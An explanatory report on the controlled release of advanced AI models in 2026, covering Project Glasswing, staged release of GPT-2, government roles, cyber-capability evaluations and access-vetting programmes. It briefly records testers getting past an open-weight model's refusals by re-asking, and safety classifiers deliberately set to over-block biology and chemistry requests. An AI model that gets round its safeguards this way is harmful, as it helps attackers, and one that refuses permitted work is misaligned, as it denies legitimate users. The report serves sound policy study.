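# Controlled release of advanced AI models to selected governments and companies

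## What is controlled release, and why do governments take part in it?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had an equally capable tool.

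This was a controlled release, in which a developer makes a model available only to recipients it has selected, or on conditions that differ between recipients. The practice applies to frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability at the time. Their riskiest abilities are usually dual-use. For example, the ability to find software flaws helps both engineers who patch them and attackers who exploit them. Developers try to block only the harmful uses with safeguards, meaning training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. In April 2026, Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to do this for Mythos Preview at scale.

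The US government now helps choose the recipients. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), developers can voluntarily work with federal officials to select "trusted partners". These partners get early access to "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the National Security Agency sets.

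### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that runs them. A company can keep that file on its own servers or a cloud provider's and let customers send requests over the internet. The servers run the model on the customer's text and return an answer, without giving the customer the file. If the company instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run their own copy.

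*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an AI model as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that hosts a model can let customers use it without letting them inspect or copy it. The developer can also check who the customers are, monitor and limit their requests, change the rules, and cut off anyone who breaks them. It loses nearly all of this control when customers download the model. They can then disable the safeguards with a little further training, or pass the model to someone the developer would not have approved. Licence keys and encrypted weights give the developer some control over local copies, but this control is less secure and doesn't let the developer see what users are doing.

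Shevlane argues that a developer cannot find a compromise by publishing just enough of the software for harmless uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code that makes it produce text. The model was unusable as published, but users who found substitute code online could use it in full.

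Mythos Preview was a hosted model throughout. AWS offered it from a single US region to organisations on an allow-list (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Hosting lets a developer withdraw and restore access to a model, which it could not do if customers had already downloaded copies. Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5, the next version, from its customers when the US government imposed export controls (legal restrictions on passing technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals). It later restored the model for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, as the notices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show.

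Withdrawing access ends only future use. A partner keeps every flaw it has already found and every program the model has already written for it. A customer can also train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, and a cap on requests slows this but does not prevent it. Most importantly, withdrawal works only if the weights stay on the servers. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

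### Three choices in a release

"Releasing" or "withholding" a model involves three decisions that a developer can make separately: when a recipient gets access, how many safeguards apply to that recipient, and in what form to supply the model. Early access means use before the general public can use the model, and fuller access means use with some safeguards removed or relaxed.

| Choice | Example |
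|---|---|
| When the recipient gets access | The White House order provides for federal agencies to use a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. |
| How many safeguards apply | Anthropic supplies one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Claude Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations. |
| In what form the model comes | AWS ran Mythos Preview on its own servers; OpenAI in 2019 let anyone download the weights of its model GPT-2. |

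Developers can give selected users early access to a model, fuller access to its capabilities, or both. Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the filters on several models at once, including ones already on the market. This is tiered access, in which groups of users get different capabilities according to how the company has vetted them. Teams in the programme get fuller access but not early access. Government testers often get both. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, including some unreleased models.

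The difference between tiers can also be small, and for most work the two products in the table, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The company attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards stepped in.

The choices are worth separating because their effects last for different lengths of time. Early access loses its value once everyone else gets the model. Fuller access lasts until someone ends it. A developer can't take back published weights, whatever it later learns about them.

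### GPT-2 and structured access

Developers were debating whether to restrict access to their models well before those models could break into computer systems. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. It published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as fake news articles, impersonations and spam. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

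OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the stages: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked at how people were using the smaller models. It also let four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, study the larger ones early. It gave these partners the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, a secure interface for sampling from it, or both.

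By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it reported that nobody had published a full-size model. Before the month ended, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the weights of one online. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, described how two master's students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that withholding the model protected nobody because so many others could rebuild it, and that a large model was also the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, had also planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

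The partners' work did produce findings relevant to the decision. Cornell's survey participants rated the credibility of GPT-2's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the medium model, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, so the final step seemed to add little danger. The Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. When OpenAI released the full weights in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases.

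This is weak evidence for staged release. OpenAI was monitoring public forums, and it conceded that state-backed groups would not show up there. The Brown copy had also been free to download since August, so the lack of visible misuse may mean only that spammers had little use for GPT-2. The episode does show how soon a delay can stop being effective when copying the model costs $50,000. Some critics at the time objected less to the delay than to how OpenAI went about it. In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained about the risk of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

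OpenAI also learned from it that each partnership needed long negotiation and that every added partner raised the chance of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting an organisation once and then letting it use several models on the same terms, which is close to how Anthropic's verification tiers work in 2026. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early recipients, partly so that auditors need not fear losing their access after an unflattering report.

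With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights on its servers instead of publishing them in stages. Customers applied for access and built their products on the hosted service. OpenAI classed proposed uses as generally safe, banned or subject to case-by-case review, and it could monitor traffic and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. It requires controls on use, along with controls that stop users from altering or rebuilding the model, since they could otherwise easily remove the controls on use. Project Glasswing meets this standard, but GPT-2 does not, because its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and anyone could modify them.

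Structured access lets a company that sells AI services decide who may have which capability, an objection Shevlane takes seriously. He replies in part that publishing the weights would not distribute that power either, because people could use the model as they liked without having any say over how others used it. For the public to have a say, he argues, the hosted service must operate within a wider system of rules, and he proposes that governments or independent civil bodies set standards for which capabilities go to whom.

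### What companies and governments bring

Four years later governments are involved, at least as much because of what companies lack as for democratic control. A company has the model and the records of its use, and it can cut off a customer. Anthropic, for example, by default keeps usage data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so it can look back at what a customer was attempting. Some customers have agreements under which it stores nothing, so it sees less of what they do. But a company knows its customers mainly from what they tell it and what they do on its service, and a customer it cuts off can try another provider.

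Governments know more about who the attackers are than AI companies do. OpenAI said in 2019 that it could not devote significant resources to state-sponsored hacking groups, and that it thought governments and specialist security firms were better equipped to follow them. Officials can also run tests that a company cannot run alone. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May 2026, allow testing in classified environments, and Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process to determine which models count as covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A government can also prosecute an intruder or forbid an export, and the Mythos 5 episode showed that it can use its legal powers against the developer too.

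On the public side the work falls mainly to six bodies.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency. Its director decides which models are covered frontier models, under the order's official text in the Federal Register.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from within the White House. The NSA has to consult its head, Sean Cairncross, who has pressed for security to weigh more in model testing, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported.
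- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian federal systems and can issue binding directives for them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* explains.
- The Commerce Department formally took the decision to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.
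- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to Commerce and tests models before and after release, but nobody is legally obliged to act on its results. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; it has $10 million a year and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body. It has no regulatory powers either, but it has between six and eight times CAISI's funding, depending on whether one takes Transformer's figure or ABC News's, and Transformer judges it the more influential of the two within its own government.

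## What is gained and lost by giving a model to chosen users first?

The main argument for giving a model to chosen users first is that it gives defenders a head start. When a model such as Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a piece of software, the maintainers can write a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and users can install it before attackers get a model of similar ability some months later. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers and maintainers would race to find the same flaws. Attackers would have the easier job, because they need only one flaw while maintainers have to repair them all.

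The idea is older than Mythos. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that anyone who discovers a dangerous ability in a model should report it to a government clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would alert agencies and companies that could defend against it, to give them as much time as possible before the public knew. The proposal was loosely based on a software security convention in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the patch is ready sooner. Project Glasswing goes further because its partners get the model itself, not only a warning.

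The head start protects users only if maintainers fix the flaws that partners find and users install the fixes. The model also has to go to the organisations that run or maintain the software attackers would target, and the head start has to last long enough for them to do the work.

The argument also assumes that attackers can't find the same flaws by other means, which is only partly true. A suspected Chinese espionage group exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter for more than two months before a fix came out, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). A head start does little against attackers who are already that skilled, but it helps more against the larger number who would become dangerous only with a better model.

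### How dangerous was the model?

Outside tests add weight to Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, and UK AISI ran the most informative ones. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to attack it. In each run it can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes.

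AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished the simulation before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

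AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten runs, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the success on Cooling Tower also suggests that the newer version is more capable.

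The simulated networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A local hospital is more likely to have a small, weakly defended network than JPMorganChase is, so the tests show the danger most clearly for organisations that were unlikely to be among the partners.

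### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic reported that by 22 May its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total in its update for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but it did report that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

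Information is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By late May it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

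Anthropic (2026) has since published a dashboard with running totals of the flaws, of every severity, that its models found in open-source projects. The totals on 2 November were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without that review | 5,087 |
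| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of what Anthropic had reported. That percentage is low partly because many of the reports were only weeks old, so the pace of patching is a better measure. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, so maintainers had added about 100 a month since then. At that rate, the remaining reports would take more than three years to clear if all of them were real.

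Not all of them are, and many are less serious than the model's ratings suggest. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic doesn't say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, so their severity may be similarly overstated. Garrity also found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, compared with 421 on the dashboard, and could not reconcile the two.

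Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six, all of low severity. cURL is one project out of 680, but his results are hard to reconcile with the 94% of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed.

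Raw counts of flaws are a poor measure of safety. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued worldwide in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Maintainers could leave most flaws unfixed without much harm if they knew which ones attackers would use, but they don't know that in advance.

A patch also protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Help Net Security reported in November that Google's security researchers had found at least one criminal operation in which an AI agent turns a newly released patch into a working attack with no human involved. Anyone slow to update is worse off than before the patch appeared, and there are now many more updates to install. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, compared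 with about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday attributes this increase to AI tools in general, not to Mythos in particular.

### How long the lead lasts

The partners' lead over users of other commercial models was short. In May, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the same result as Mythos Preview a month earlier. The research group Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 as available to software developers from 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. AISI's result doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped attackers from using GPT-5.5 for the same purpose.

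Open-weight models are a better marker of when the head start ends, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can withdraw them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. Both estimates use an index that combines many tests of general ability, so they are weak evidence about hacking specifically.

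UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on hacking tasks. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

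AISI treats the seven-month figure as the weaker evidence because it is based on only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

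Later tests suggest that open models could take longer to catch up. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer had scheduled for open release in July, was well below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap in general ability is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

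Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) similarly predicted in June that many other companies would probably have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The head start therefore seems to last between four months and a year. Nobody can set its length in advance, because it ends when another developer publishes a comparable model.

### A worked example

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that defenders fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. After T months, 0.85^T of the original flaws remain, so defenders have fixed 1 − 0.85^T of them, or about 48% after four months and 68% after seven. Extending the lead from four months to seven would therefore let defenders fix another fifth of the original flaws. Fixing 90% would take about 14 months, which is longer than any of the lags above.

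If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking access to an attacker, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients would be 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 39% with 50 recipients and about 87% with 200. Glasswing had roughly 50 partners at first, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more.

More recipients make a leak more likely, but they may also get more flaws fixed. If the extra 150 recipients raised the share of remaining flaws fixed each month from 15% to 20%, the total share fixed after four months would rise from 48% to 59%. Whether that is worth raising the chance of a leak from 39% to 87% depends on how much damage a leak does. If the model is hosted, the developer can cut off a stolen account, so the damage may be small if it notices the theft quickly. It could not cut off access to stolen weights.

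The first calculation is too optimistic. It assumes a steady rate, but maintainers tend to fix the easy flaws first. It leaves out the new flaws that come with each software version, and it counts a flaw as gone once a patch exists, even if half the users never install it. The 15% monthly rate may also be too high. Anthropic's open-source figures show 12% fixed after seven months, which works out to just under 2% a month, although those figures include many recent reports. Companies repairing their own code are probably much faster.

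The estimated chance of a leak could be too high or too low. Recipients carry different risks, since a large bank guards its accounts better than a small charity does. Their risks are also not independent, because they share contractors and cloud providers. In the extreme case where every leak came through one shared contractor, the chance of a leak would be the same with 200 recipients as with 50. The calculation also leaves out the length of access, although a recipient with access for a year has more chances to leak than one with access for a month.

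It also counts only leaks of access to the model, but a partner or maintainer could also leak details of the flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that this happened twice to the research firm Calif in autumn 2026. Details of a flaw in the programming language PHP got out before the agreed publication date, the same happened with a flaw in Java a month later, and both times the maintainers had to rush out fixes. Hackaday doesn't connect either leak with Glasswing, but a programme that finds thousands of unpatched flaws creates many more secrets that could leak.

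### What the delay costs everyone else

Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its expansion. The others benefit indirectly, and the benefit can be large. Anthropic estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anyone who uses Firefox gets Mozilla's fixes for free. But a small company gets no help with software it wrote itself or with a badly configured server, and Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks like these in AISI's tests.

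Recipients also gain an advantage over competitors without access. Glasswing's launch partners would normally have competed for technology like this, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Sharing it stops any one partner from pulling ahead of the others, but doesn't help rivals outside the group. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and Anthropic's best at programming, so it could be useful well beyond security. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and a smaller rival could not test its products against the model. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage to the programme. Nobody seems to have measured how much the partners benefited. The benefit was probably modest over a few months, but it would accumulate if the same companies received every new model first.

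Outside researchers lose the chance to check what the developer claims. In June, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results make that hard to accept in full, but AISI mostly tested attacks on networks, which is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in real software. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6, but in a different version of Firefox, so the comparison was not controlled. An independent researcher with access to both models could test them on the same code.

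Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. As a partial solution, its ledger lists a hash, a short code computed from the full description, for each finding Anthropic reports or plans to report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but when Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged. The hashes don't let outsiders check how the model performs on software of their own choosing.

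### Releasing to everyone, or to nobody

Supporters of wide release argue that there are far more defenders than any list of partners could include, and that many of them can protect themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents from OpenAI broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Defenders can also run an open-weight model privately and rely on it not to change or disappear.

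Anthropic's own figures partly support this. In spring 2026 it released a code-scanning product to its business customers, who in the first three weeks used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker but widely available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to all of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Giving a decent model to people who can change the code may therefore get more flaws fixed than giving the best model to a few.

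The argument against wide release is that attackers would get the same tool and adapt faster. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Safeguards might stop attackers while still letting defenders use the model, but in May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Open-weight models have even weaker safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The case for wide release is therefore good for hosted models with safeguards that work, but much weaker for publishing the weights of a model this capable.

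One could also argue against releasing such a model to anyone. As long as maintainers can't keep up with the flaws they already know about, finding thousands more protects few people and creates a list that attackers would want to steal. The developer could instead keep the model to itself and report only as many serious flaws as maintainers can handle, which would avoid the risk of partners leaking access.

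But the flaws exist whether or not the developer looks for them, and other people are looking. The team behind OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, has several times seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher then found independently. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A developer working alone also can't search the private code of banks and software companies, which can repair it themselves without waiting for volunteers. And GPT-5.5 came on the market so soon afterwards that withholding Mythos Preview would have gained little time.

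The complaint about overloaded maintainers is harder to answer. Many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as find flaws, which helps with their own software. In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers of open-source projects request a scan and check the results themselves. Maintainers get reports sooner this way, but they also have to do the checking, which many already lacked time for.

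## How do AI companies choose who gets early or fuller access?

A head start only helps if the right organisations get it, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose most of the recipients themselves. Anthropic began in April with a list of about 50 organisations. By December, all three companies had standing programmes for security teams, and Anthropic and OpenAI also had programmes for biologists. The programmes differ mostly in how much applicants must prove and how much of the process outsiders can see.

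### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It doesn't name the 40 or so others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Mythos Preview to partners through their cloud services.

The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than most volunteer maintainers could have afforded. Anthropic offered free usage and also committed to donating $4 million to open-source security organisations.

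The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June were based in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Others were vendors whose code many organisations and governments run. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic.

That criterion measures how badly an organisation needs protection, not how safely it would handle the model. For safe handling, Anthropic had security requirements that each newcomer had to meet before getting access, but it didn't specify them in the announcement. A water company that was not on the list could not tell whether it had failed to meet them or Anthropic had never considered it.

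### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Like the later 5.2 versions, they are the same model with different safeguards. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Fable 5 runs with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. These include requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners who moved to Mythos 5 got it without the cybersecurity safeguards.

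Under the April arrangement, organisations that Anthropic had not selected had no access to the model. Since June they have had the full model for most work, and Anthropic has selected only who gets the riskiest functions. Exclusion now does much less harm to an ordinary software company. The change helps drug companies less, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to be overcautious and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. Anthropic kept the same split for the next version in September, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

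### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Glasswing's announcements describe no regular way to apply, and in June Anthropic said it wanted a more systematic one. As a result, it replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three in October. The top two levels are for red teams, which test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
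|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits (working attack code) | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
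| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is unusually specific about the evidence applicants provide. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work.

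For Red Team Access, an established testing firm must provide one further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with no such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent client reference or redacted report. An in-house red team must document its company's security programme; a government red team is exempt from this requirement but must meet most of the other conditions.

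Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. It relies more on trust for the applicant's own security, where organisations only attest that they use strong login methods, control their devices and run background checks on staff. Anthropic's software can enforce some of this, for example by keeping access switched off until an administrator disables long-lived access keys, but it can't confirm that anyone ran the background checks.

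Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems and independent searches for flaws under the rules of a bug bounty programme. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval for each service, and its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Some uses are banned at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

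Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can still use the general models and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic promises to email its decision, but the article doesn't mention any duty to explain it or any way to appeal.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began by vetting individual users rather than choosing a list of institutions. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added levels for users who did more to prove that they were defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. By June OpenAI had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised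 attacks.

In August OpenAI reorganised the vetted levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI uses filters around its models to block risky requests, and also trains the models to decline some of them. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, but left the training in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. So for this kind of work, users gain a great deal from Red approval and almost nothing from Blue. OpenAI designed the test around these requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday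 defence, where the filters were probably the main obstacle.

An individual who wants Blue access must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and log in with a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to meet the new account rules or lose access. In August it said approved individuals could have Blue or Red access. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, though a few may hold it as an exception.

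The rules for organisations are vaguer. OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and the defensive work it plans. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It lists no certificates or registrations that would qualify a firm for Red, so applicants can't judge their chances as they could with Anthropic's list. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red.

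OpenAI's approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass access on to their own customers. Under the contract, if a user breaks the terms and someone else suffers a loss, the user must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual cap on the user's liability doesn't apply. OpenAI exempts governments that cannot legally agree to this.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

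In September 2026 OpenAI applied these levels to a more dangerous model, GPT-6 Astra. It was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules. A model with that rating can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains.

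OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days. That was too little time for anyone to patch much software, so protection had to come almost entirely from the safeguards on the general version and from the choice of who could use Astra without them.

OpenAI gave the full cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were individuals and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name them, but said it would widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", a condition outsiders cannot check.

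By the end of November, OpenAI had only partly widened access. Organisations with Red approval, and Blue users working inside them, could use Astra with fewer refusals. Other Blue users got Astra with the same safeguards as the general public. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI requires Red approval without exception. Red approval doesn't remove every safeguard, so its holders may still have less access than the alpha testers had.

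### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Glasswing had in June. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists three priority groups: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and the technology platforms that much other software depends on. The partners first received Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, and CodeMender, which uses the model to find flaws and write patches.

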